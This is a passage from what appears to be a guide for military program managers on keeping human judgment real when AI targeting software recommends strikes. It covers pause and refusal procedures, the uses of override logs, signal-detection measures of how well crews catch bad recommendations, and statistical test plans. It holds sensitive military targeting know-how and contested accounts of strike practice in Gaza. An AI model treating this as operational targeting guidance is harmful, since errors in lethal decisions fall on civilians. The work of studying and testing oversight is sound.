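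Two of Abraham's sources had similarly said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and had previously permitted none. If so, an officer who had an hour for each target and knew exactly who it was could still have approved a strike that killed a family. The military denies setting such limits for whole categories of target and says its legal policy did not change during the war.

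Political leaders reportedly pushed for more strikes too. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By the 35th day of the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

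Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, argues that AI supplied the means for killing that leaders already intended. If he is right, commanders are responsible for the thresholds, but the software also contributed, because a loose threshold produces far fewer strikes when analysts have to build every target by hand. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the effect came from the thresholds and how much from the software.

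Experts also disagree about the law. Woodcock and Rehak concluded that using Lavender leads to systematic violations. GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026) reports that US officials told the journalist Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict, though it was "leaning in towards autonomous processes".

### Procedures to deliver with the system

A program manager can't stop a commander from shouting for more targets, but can make it easier for an officer to resist that pressure. The following procedures are starting points for the unit to adapt, and nobody has tested them as a set.

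Any operator can pause a single target. The shift leader can pause a whole category, such as buildings in one city, and the commander can pause the system. Only someone with at least as much authority as the person who ordered the pause can lift it, and they must record what has changed. Warnings of incoming fire stay on throughout. A paused targeting system could continue with surveillance only, which Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* recommends as the default in uncertain conditions.

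An operator who needs more time to decide on a fixed target says "need time" or presses a button, and automatically gets another ten minutes. After that, the shift leader decides. A superior who refuses more time takes over the decision, and the approval carries the superior's name. This moves the blame for haste to the person who demanded it. Asking for time won't work when a missile is seconds away, so the crew then follows the default that the commander set beforehand.

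To record disagreement, the operator selects "disagree" and can add reasons after the shift. If a superior approves the strike anyway, both opinions stay in the record and neither person can edit them. Khachatryan similarly calls for tamper-resistant records that link each stage of a system's life to identifiable people.

**Changing thresholds.** Only a named commander can lower the confidence the software needs before it reports a target, and a shortage of targets is not an acceptable reason to do so. The change expires after 24 hours unless the commander renews it. Every operator's screen shows the error rate measured at the new setting, or "error rate unknown" if nobody has tested it. The limit on expected civilian harm belongs in the rules of engagement, and a program office has no authority over it. The software should display the current limit and record who changed it.

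**Questioning an order.** An operator who suspects that an order is unlawful needs a route that doesn't end with the person who gave it:

1. The operator asks for clarification and states the specific doubt, such as "I think this is a working clinic."
2. If the doubt remains, the operator marks the strike "legal concern". The software holds it and does not offer it to another operator.
3. The concern goes at the same moment to the legal adviser and to the commander one level above the person who gave the order.
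4. If the legal adviser has already approved the target, a second lawyer at a higher headquarters reviews it.
5. If someone repeats an order that is still clearly unlawful, the operator refuses it and reports it. The contact card includes somebody outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general, the official who investigates complaints in US forces.

The unit's lawyers must check these steps against national law, since a software procedure cannot protect anyone from a court martial. Higher headquarters also has to staff the telephone at night. Some operators will raise concerns about lawful strikes, and the delay will make a few of those strikes too late. The unit can limit such delays by setting a deadline for the legal answer. If no answer arrives by then, the default for planned strikes is to hold fire.

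### What override logs are for

A unit can use the log to find faults in the software, but the same log can make officers afraid to disagree with the software. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. A log provides only traceability. If it records every click by a lieutenant but omits the colonel's demand to double the pace, investigators will probably blame the lieutenant. The log should therefore include changes of pace and threshold, refused requests for more time, and the number of reviewers on duty.

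| Permitted use | Prohibited use |
|---|---|
| Finding recommendations that officers often reject, and correcting the software | Ranking officers by speed or by how often they agree with the software |
| Showing that a unit needs more reviewers or a slower pace | Setting a quota for approvals or a ceiling on overrides |
| Choosing cases for training, with names removed | Deciding promotions or writing performance reports |
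| Investigating a particular strike or a suspected crime | Searching an officer's past overrides for something to punish |

Commanders legitimately need to know whether an officer is bad at the job, but exercises with seeded errors are a better way to find out than counting overrides in live operations. An officer with many overrides may have poor judgment or may have been assigned the most difficult area.

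A custodian outside the unit, such as a lawyer at higher headquarters, should hold the names and release them only for a specific investigation. In a team of three, everyone will know who was on shift anyway, so the ban on using overrides in performance reports matters more than anonymity.

### Draft procedures from Australia

The Cove, the Australian Army website, has published an article with five draft procedures for units to discuss and try. They are not doctrine. In the article's hypothetical scenario, a commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended.

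| Draft procedure | How it works | What a program manager could add |
|---|---|---|
| Call and response | The operator states the recommendation, confidence score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | The strongest evidence against the target |
| Bias flag | Staff tag targets whose data is of unknown origin, came from an ally or passed through a recently updated model | A rule that the extra paperwork doesn't fall on whoever raised the flag |
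| Second pair of eyes | Another authority must agree to higher-risk strikes, within a maximum delay | Hold fire if the delay runs out |
| Legal officer's script | The lawyer asks five set questions and the commander acknowledges them | A shorter version for urgent strikes |
| After-action review | The unit records the model, its confidence and the checks made for each strike | The same record for rejected recommendations |

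The script contains the best idea in the set. One question is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the unit holds "independent of the AI". That question would have exposed the gap that Abraham's sources described. Another is what the commander would want to know with ten more seconds, which lets a junior lawyer raise a doubt without accusing anyone. But the lawyer in the scenario has only 30 seconds to advise, or six seconds per question, and could easily read the questions aloud without anyone thinking about the answers.

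Staff may also soon stop noticing the bias flag in a coalition that relies on an ally's software, because nearly every target would qualify for it. The flag doesn't stop a strike, either.

The Australian drafts give better guidance than the procedures above on what people should say to each other in the last minute. They don't cover who may pause the software, who may change its confidence threshold, or where an operator should report a suspected unlawful order. A lieutenant who reads "You can say no" in the article would also need to know whom to tell.

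### What to put in the fielding agreement

Program managers can supply default settings, logs and model procedures, but they can't set the command climate, meaning what people in a unit believe will happen to them if they object. A colonel who humiliates one officer for postponing a strike can quickly undo all of these procedures. Greipl, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks even safeguards that force people to engage with AI advice are unlikely to be sufficient.

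The program manager does have some influence before handing the system over. A fielding agreement is the document in which the program office and the receiving command settle what each will provide. It should include these commitments:

- The command names the people who can pause the system, change thresholds and answer legal concerns, with a deputy for each.
- The command states how many trained reviewers it will keep on duty, and the program office sets the software's release rate to match.
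- The commander signs the list of permitted and prohibited log uses and agrees not to set approval quotas.
- The commander tells the staff in person that they may postpone a strike or disagree, and attends the refusal training.
- The program office receives the logs every month, without names, and can interview operators privately.
- Both sides name a senior official outside the unit who hears about breaches and has the authority to order a correction.

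The last commitment may be the hardest to obtain, because commanders dislike giving a program office a way to complain about them. Without it, the program manager could watch a unit approve 1,000 strikes in a row and have nobody to report it to. The agreement should also lapse when the commander leaves, so that the successor must read and sign it.

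## Measuring whether people really exercise discretion

Even after a commander signs every commitment in a fielding agreement, the staff may keep approving whatever the software recommends. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject, is a poor measure of whether this is happening, though a program office will probably start with it because the log already contains it. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is checking the recommendations or that the software is nearly always right, and an excellent crew and a useless one can both have a rate of 10%.

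### Three crews

Three crews each judge the same 200 yes-or-no cases, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher. The AI's recommendation is right in 180 cases and wrong in 20. Crew A accepts every recommendation. Crew B overrides 18 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones. Crew C overrides 5 right ones and 15 wrong ones.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 10% | 10% |
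| Correct final decisions | 180 (90%) | 164 (82%) | 190 (95%) |
| Share of wrong advice caught | 0 of 20 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Share of right advice rejected | 0 of 180 (0%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Undefined | 0 | 2.6 |

Crews B and C have the same override rate, but Crew B rejects right and wrong advice equally often, as if it had chosen 20 cases at random. It would have done better by accepting all the advice.

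The last row comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong recommendation. If H is the share of wrong advice caught and F is the share of right advice rejected, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity is z for the share of wrong advice caught minus z for the share of right advice rejected. Crew B scores −1.28 − (−1.28) = 0, and Crew C scores 0.67 − (−1.91), or about 2.6. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), a person who scores 0 cannot tell signal from noise, and the task gets easier as the score rises.

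Crew A has no score because z(0%) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests, describes a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one case to each total. This gives Crew A a d′ of about 0.8, which looks like modest skill even though the crew never rejected anything. The score is above zero only because half a case is a larger share of 20 than of 180. Testers should print the raw counts beside any corrected score and write "no overrides" for a crew like this one.

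Both shares have to be measured in exercises with seeded errors. Investigations of real strikes are a poor substitute, because hardly anyone investigates a strike that an officer declined. The live override rate is still worth watching for sudden changes. If it falls from 10% to 1% in the week that a commander doubles the pace, someone should ask the staff what happened.

None of these figures covers targets or dangers that the software never flagged. To test those cases, testers need to deliberately omit information, such as a clinic from the map of protected sites, and count how many people notice.

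### Skill and caution are different things

A fourth crew, D, overrides 18 wrong recommendations and 18 right ones. Its d′ is 2.56, almost the same as Crew C's, but only 90% of its decisions are correct, the same share as Crew A's. Crew D tells right advice from wrong about as well as Crew C does, but it needs less evidence before it overrides.

Signal detection theory measures that threshold separately, as the criterion c:

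c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher value means more reluctance to override. Crew C scores 0.62 and Crew D scores 0. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement with the AI can both fail to reveal a change in this threshold. A new screen might make a crew like D as reluctant to override as Crew C without making anyone better at spotting errors. A program office that tracked only accuracy would then credit the screen with improving the crew's judgment.

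Whether crew C or crew D is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Crew C lets 5 wrong strikes through and loses 5 sound ones. Crew D lets 2 wrong strikes through and loses 18 sound ones. Crew D therefore lets through 3 fewer wrong strikes but loses 13 more sound ones, so it is better if a wrong strike is more than 4.3 times as bad as a lost sound one (13 ÷ 3).

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a general formula for the best threshold. In slightly simplified form, an officer should override when the evidence is at least β times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one:

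β = (share of advice that is right ÷ share that is wrong) × (harm of rejecting right advice ÷ harm of accepting wrong advice)

If the AI is right 90% of the time and a wrong strike does as much harm as a wrong override, β is 9, so the officer needs strong evidence of an error before overriding. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a wrong override, β falls to 1, and the officer should override whenever the evidence points even slightly towards an error. The commander, not the tester, has to supply the ratio of harms.

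### What the West Point experiment measured

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on how future officers respond to AI advice. They compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier nine-country survey. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wing taper, wing tips and tail.

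After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

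| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as an adjusted share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 229 of 516 (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) |

The first two rows describe the same kind of error with different denominators. The denominator for the 3.9% includes rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, so counting only those rounds roughly doubles the rate. The second row comes from a statistical model of the 870 wrong-advice rounds from both groups, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. A program manager who wants to know how often officers follow a bad recommendation needs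 the second row.

The third row is weak evidence for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected roughly 90% of its correct recommendations, which is hard to believe.

The probable explanation is that the paper counts anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly and then saw the AI agree had no reason to switch. The paper describes counting only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but its totals don't fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 516. The advice would have contradicted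 the cadet in only about half of those. Much of the 45% is therefore probably agreement, so the figure is weak evidence that cadets distrust good advice.

The remedy is to split results by the person's first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The first rate measures underuse of advice and the second measures overuse, so a program manager should ask for both.

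### Why the study can't credit training

The experiment cannot establish Defense One's (2026) claim that West Point's focus on AI "seemed to work", because nobody assigned cadets to the training at random. West Point selects its students, and 45% of the cadets invited to take part completed the survey. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reasonably reply that recognizing aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, but willingness to take advice from an AI might.

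The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. Guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice, so some of what the paper calls automation bias may have been sensible. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The experiment also did not test missed alerts. When participants received no advice, the round ended without a chance to revise their answer, so the results cover only the errors people make by following an AI.

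One result suggests good judgment. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still being tested (4.6%), while civilians barely distinguished between the two. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right in this experiment, but in a real command post, how thoroughly an adviser has been tested should help predict whether its advice is right.

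### Judgments that have no answer key

A staff may have to choose between two lawful plans, neither of which is clearly correct. Nobody can calculate d′ for that choice, but a tester can still measure what the decision depends on.

One method is to give matched groups opposite recommendations. Forty officers might study the same case, in which they can strike a fuel depot tonight or wait two days for more intelligence. The tester randomly assigns them to two groups with a similar mix of ranks and experience. The software recommends striking to one group and waiting to the other. If 16 of 20 officers in the first group choose to strike and 6 of 20 in the second, the recommendation changed the share choosing to strike by 50 percentage points (80% minus 30%). A result of 0 would mean that the recommendation made no difference, and 100 would mean that every officer followed it.

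A third group that receives no recommendation shows which way the software's advice shifts decisions. If 75% of officers in that group choose to strike, the advice led many officers to wait but hardly any to strike. Repeating the test with the same advice under a human staff officer's name also helps, because a colleague's opinion influences people too.

*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), used a comparison of that kind with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the expected civilian harm was high, and it disappeared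 when the information was more detailed.

The study found no automation bias, which is evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to machines. But a lower approval rate for AI advice doesn't show whether the approvals were right, or how officers behave when their superiors demand more targets, as some of the sources on Lavender described.

The goal is for people to use correct advice as well as reject wrong advice. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers watch video clips and decide whether to shoot an approaching person. Some clips carried labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Wrong labels didn't mislead them, but correct labels didn't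 help them, even though they had room to improve. In one set of clips, they made more mistakes when the person held a camera instead of a rifle. The trainees knew in advance that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore all the labels. Measuring clicks in a simulation was still a better test than asking the trainees what they would do.

A second method varies the commander's intent. In the invented results below, two staffs decide whether to destroy a bridge. The commander either needs the bridge for an advance on Thursday or wants to stop enemy reinforcements tonight, and the software recommends either destroying it or leaving it alone.

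| Commander's intent | Software's advice | Staff X destroys the bridge | Staff Y destroys the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the bridge on Thursday | Destroy | 30% | 85% |
| Use the bridge on Thursday | Leave | 10% | 15% |
| Stop reinforcements tonight | Destroy | 90% | 95% |
| Stop reinforcements tonight | Leave | 70% | 25% |

Changing the commander's intent moves Staff X's decisions by 60 points, while changing the software's advice moves them by 20. For Staff Y the figures are 10 and 70, so the software's advice influences Staff Y far more than the commander's intent does. If the real system takes the commander's intent into account, testers have to make the test version ignore it in some cases so that they can separate the two influences.

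Observers can also count the options a staff considers. They should record how many came from outside the software's list and whether "wait" or "do not strike" was among them. Three routes to the same target count as one option. Two observers should separately judge which options are distinct, without knowing which version of the software the staff used.

Restraint, the choice to leave a lawful target alone, should also be measured separately. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that software erodes restraint by supplying lawful targets faster than any staff could find them, perhaps fifty a day instead of a hundred a year. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical. A testing program could check part of it by giving two groups, one with the software and one without, the same lawful, low-value targets and comparing how many each group leaves alone.

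Scoring rules from civilian tests can wrongly penalize restraint in military tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts holding or refusing as a false alarm if no written rule is broken. That may suit an office worker who should raise the matter with a manager. But when rules of engagement permit a strike without requiring it, the same scoring would mark an officer down for using discretion not to strike.

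### Time, workload and stated trust

When a crew catches few errors, testers need to know why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, which depends on warning signs being available and noticed, from intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to act. An officer who never saw the old date on a building's record needs a better screen, but more time is what's needed if the officer saw the date with only four seconds left to act.

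Review time is easy to record, but the average can mislead. Two officers may both average 60 seconds per target, though one spends 60 seconds on every target while the other spends 15 seconds on targets like a radar in the desert and three minutes on targets like a building beside a school. The second pattern is more likely to reflect judgment. Testers should also record how much time was available, because a ten-second decision should be interpreted differently if the officer had twenty minutes than if only ten seconds were available.

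Couch and Miller list inadequate time and lack of mental capacity as separate threats to human autonomy, so a test needs to measure workload as well as available time. Staff can rate their workload after each session. A small second task, such as answering routine radio calls, provides a check that doesn't rely on their opinion. If they answer the calls much more slowly when the target list grows, they have little attention left for questioning a recommendation.

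Trust questionnaires are cheap, so program offices will be tempted to rely on them. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read descriptions of imaginary military AI systems and rated their trust in them from one to five. The descriptions differed at random in nine features, including precision, human control, civilian deaths and regulation.

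Average trust, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered average trust to 0.47. Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that servicemembers defer uncritically to machines.

The survey responses show that senior officers disapprove of uncritical deference. But the officers received no recommendations, so the survey could not test whether they would follow a bad one. They gave matching answers 87% of the time when the same description came up twice, so their opinions were fairly stable, but those opinions may not predict what they would do in a crisis. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a crisis. Social pressure is also a problem, because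 officers know that "I would check carefully" is the respectable answer.

The West Point data show how little stated trust can reveal about how well people use AI advice. Cadets and civilians scored almost the same on trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, yet civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. In the statistical model, people's views of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. A trust survey can help a program office find out why staff avoid a tool, but it shouldn't count as evidence that they use the tool well.

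### Does adding a person make decisions worse?

Crew B made the AI less accurate by getting involved, and substantial evidence suggests that most real crews may do the same. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences using Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

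The average conceals a large split. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experimental design show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
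| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, practicing a task without the AI should make officers better at using it, as well as preparing them for its failure.

Newer AI has not removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison, they trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by more than before (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This last finding supports assigning each decision in the inventory separately instead of having a person recheck everything, though it is exploratory and the human checks on the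 AI agents' work were small.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why combining people and AI adds so little. The study's questions covered general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right, and a system that sent each question to either the AI or people, depending on their confidence, got 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the people were right in only 8.9% of cases, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those cases.

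Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy on the hardest questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting right answers, and they did not get significantly better at catching wrong ones. The participants were online workers and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model by current standards. Stronger models probably leave fewer mistakes for an untrained person to catch. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) likewise found no gain from averaging the best human forecaster's predictions with the best model's.

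Some evidence suggests that the experiments understate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 told participants whether their answers were right. Explanations were associated with better joint results when people also got this feedback (g = 0.30), and with worse ones when they did not (g = −0.31). The positive figure is uncertain, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Targeting staff often learn the truth about a strike late or never, so their work is closer to the experiments without feedback, but exercises can provide it.

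Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Separate judgment was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI.

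The AI in those data was right 77% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, the separate judgments would therefore gain about 80 correct decisions when the AI was right and lose about 27 when it was wrong. If failing to correct the AI is more than three times as bad as rejecting its good advice, the less accurate arrangement is better. The tie-breaker also requires more staff, since people and AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. For planned strikes, a unit could keep the separate first judgments and hold fire whenever a disagreement remains.

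So the objection is right about some decisions. If the question is whether an aircraft has enough fuel, and the software alone does better than the software with a reviewer, the reviewer should do something else. The objection is much weaker when the question is whether expected civilian harm is excessive, because that judgment has no answer key and the law gives it to a person. Every test should include the AI alone, people alone, and the two together, because otherwise a program office can't tell whether it has a Crew B or a Crew C.

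### How people can game each measure

Any of these measures will become unreliable if someone's promotion or contract payment depends on it. The best protection is to report them in pairs, so that cheating on one makes another look worse. For example, someone who rejects all advice will score perfectly on catching wrong advice but will score zero on accepting right advice.

| Measure | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
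|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reject a few harmless recommendations to reach a target | Set no target, and investigate sudden changes |
| Share of wrong advice caught | Reject nearly everything, or plant obvious errors | Report the share of right advice rejected, and have outsiders write the errors |
| Share of right advice rejected | Approve everything | Report the share of wrong advice caught |
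| Sensitivity (d′) | Drop doubtful cases after seeing the results | Fix the cases and the answer key beforehand, and publish the raw counts |
| Omissions noticed | Tell staff which kind of site will be missing | Change the kind of omission each time |
| Effect of opposite recommendations | Tell staff to ignore the software during the test | Check that right advice still improves their accuracy on cases with an answer key |
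| Effect of the commander's intent | Coach staff to react to certain phrases | Reword the intent and use new cases |
| Options considered | Add plans that nobody would choose | Have observers judge whether each option was serious |
| Lawful targets left alone | Add worthless targets that anyone would decline | Give both groups the same targets, chosen by outsiders |
| Review time | Leave an entry open while doing something else | Ask what the image showed |
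| Workload rating | Tell staff to report that the pace is manageable | Add a second task and measure response times |
| Stated trust | Give the answer the commander wants | Keep answers anonymous, and never use them as proof of behaviour |
| Accuracy compared with the AI alone | Compare the crew with an older or weaker version | Use the fielded version and the same cases |

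## Testing before fielding and after each software change

Testers can tell a careful crew from a careless one only if they know which recommendations are wrong, so most of the testing has to happen before the software handles real targets. A program manager can run this testing in four stages, starting with the cheapest, because a confusing button costs far less to fix on a prototype than in forty command posts.

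| Stage | Who takes part | What testers compare | Seeded errors | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | Eight reviewers and two commanders, one at a time | The old screen and the new one | Two wrong recommendations among six | Everyone can find the evidence, reject, postpone and stop without help |
| Simulator trial | Six complete staffs | No AI, AI with the old screen, AI with the new screen | 10 wrong recommendations among 96 in each shift | All six staffs catch more errors with the new screen than with the old one |
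| Operational test | Twelve other staffs, in field conditions | No AI and AI with the new screen | The same, plus protected sites missing from the map | The thresholds in the plan below |
| Limited fielding | One unit, for 60 days, on a restricted set of targets | The unit's live work and its test results | None in live work, and a weekly exercise on a training copy | The catch rate holds and nobody reports a serious incident |

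In a walkthrough, officers work through a few cases and say aloud what they are looking for. Ten officers are enough to reveal interface problems, such as a "postpone" button that none of them can find, but too few to show how often officers catch errors.

Testers use the simulator trial to choose between the old screen and the new one. Each of six staffs works one shift without AI, one with the old screen and one with the new. These conditions can come in six orders, so each staff can follow a different one, which keeps practice from favouring whichever condition comes last. The sets of targets should rotate too, in case one set is easier. If the two screens were equally good, all six staffs would do better with the new one in only about one trial in 64, but at least five would do better in about one in nine. If exactly five do better, testers should therefore add more staffs before concluding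 that the new screen is better.

During limited fielding, evaluators don't have a set of known correct answers, because nobody should plant errors in live work. A second team can instead review a random sample of the unit's targets without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original officer's decision. Evaluators can then investigate the cases where the team and the officer disagree, although both may make the same mistake about a target.

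### Real staffs, a wartime pace and commanders

Test participants should be the kind of people who will use the system, rather than the supplier's employees, who already know the interface, or instructors, who know which errors to expect. The test also needs whole staffs, because an officer who doubts a label will usually consult the shift leader or the lawyer before rejecting it.

A realistic pace means the planned number of targets over a full shift, including slow hours and sudden rushes. In tests, Patriot crews repeated their old mistakes especially when events didn't go as planned. A demonstration in which six officers review ten targets would not have exposed those mistakes.

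Commanders should be test subjects because they set the pace and decide how much risk to accept. If an actor plays the commander, the test leaves out the person most likely to cut review time. Testers can have a mock higher headquarters demand twice as many targets, then watch what the commander does. The commander may decide to add reviewers, accept a backlog or openly shorten the reviews, but fails the test by letting reviews shrink without telling anyone, even if the staff happens to catch every error that day.

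### How many seeded errors are enough

If crews see 60 seeded errors and accept none of them, the true rate at which such crews accept errors could still be about 5%. At a true rate of exactly 5%, there would still be a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of 60 clean results in a row. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate at about 3 ÷ n after no failures in n independent trials. Thirty clean trials therefore support a claim of "below 10%", and a claim of "below 1%" requires 300.

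The trials have to be independent, though, and showing 60 errors to one crew doesn't make 60 independent trials. If that crew has an unusually sharp analyst, it will catch error after error, and the results won't show how other crews would perform. Suppose one crew in ten approves everything it sees. A test with one crew would miss the problem nine times in ten, while a test with 20 crews would miss it about one time in eight.

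Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent trials a set of repeated ones is worth:

effective number = number of errors ÷ [1 + (errors per crew − 1) × r]

Here r measures how alike the results from one crew are. It is 0 if knowing the crew doesn't help predict the result, and 1 if each crew catches either everything or nothing. The table uses an assumed value of 0.1. A program should estimate its own value from the simulator trial.

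| How the 60 errors are divided | Effective number | Highest plausible rate if crews accept none |
|---|---|---|
| 60 crews, one error each | 60 | 5% |
| 20 crews, three each | 50 | 6% |
| 6 crews, ten each | 32 | 9% |
| 2 crews, thirty each | 15 | 20% |

Adding crews therefore improves the test more than adding errors, but it also costs more. A program that can get only six crews should still run the test and report "probably below 9%" instead of "no errors accepted".

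### A test plan for a targeting aid

The plan below is for software that labels buildings and recommends strikes on fixed targets. About one in ten of its recommendations is wrong. Each staff has four reviewers, a shift leader, a lawyer and a commander. Each reviewer checks three targets an hour, so the staff covers 96 targets in an eight-hour shift, and the software is wrong about 10 of them. The map also omits two protected sites in each shift.

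Twelve staffs take part in the operational test. Each works one shift with the software and one without it, and half start with the software. In a four-hour session afterward, the mock headquarters demands double the pace, the software fails for half an hour, and an order arrives to strike a clinic that is plainly operating. The test takes 84 people and 1,680 hours of staff time, and the simulator trial before it takes another 1,008 hours.

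Before the first shift, the program manager, the receiving commander and an independent tester sign these thresholds:

| Result with the new screen | Field it | Restrict its use | Redesign and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 120 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 12 | 13 or more |
| Sound recommendations rejected, out of 1,032 | 51 or fewer | 52 to 103 | 104 or more |
| Missing protected sites noticed, out of 24 | 22 or more | 18 to 21 | 17 or fewer |
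| Targets with the full 20 minutes available | 95% or more | 85% to just under 95% | Below 85% |
| Commanders who protect the review time or openly record a cut, out of 12 | 11 or 12 | 9 or 10 | 8 or fewer |

The program bases its decision on the worst result, so it redesigns the screen if the staffs reject 150 sound recommendations, even if they accept only two wrong ones. If the staffs approve more wrong targets with the software than without it, and a redesign doesn't reverse that, the program withdraws the software.

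The first row comes from the sample-size formula. With r at 0.1, 120 errors across 12 staffs give about as much information as 63 independent ones. If staffs accept four of the 120, the result is consistent with a true acceptance rate of just under 10%. If they accept twelve, it is consistent with a rate of almost 20%, so staffs can catch nine in ten errors during the test and still let nearly one in five through afterwards. A strict pass mark can also reject software that some program managers would have been happy to field. The software will usually pass if staffs truly accept 2% of errors, but it will fail more often than not if they accept 5%.

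Suppose the staffs accept 9 of the 120 errors, and 7 of those 9 are buildings near homes. The thresholds call for restricted use, so the unit gets the software only for isolated bases while the designers work on the other cases. The testers should check that restriction with new cases, because a category can look good by luck in any one set of results. They should also list the possible categories in the plan before testing starts.

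Even if all twelve staffs refuse the order to strike the clinic, the true rate of obedience could still be above 20%, and no affordable test could show that it is close to zero. If even one staff carries out the order, that should therefore trigger an investigation into whether the screen, the procedures or the commander caused it.

### What the Pentagon's manual and readiness scale add

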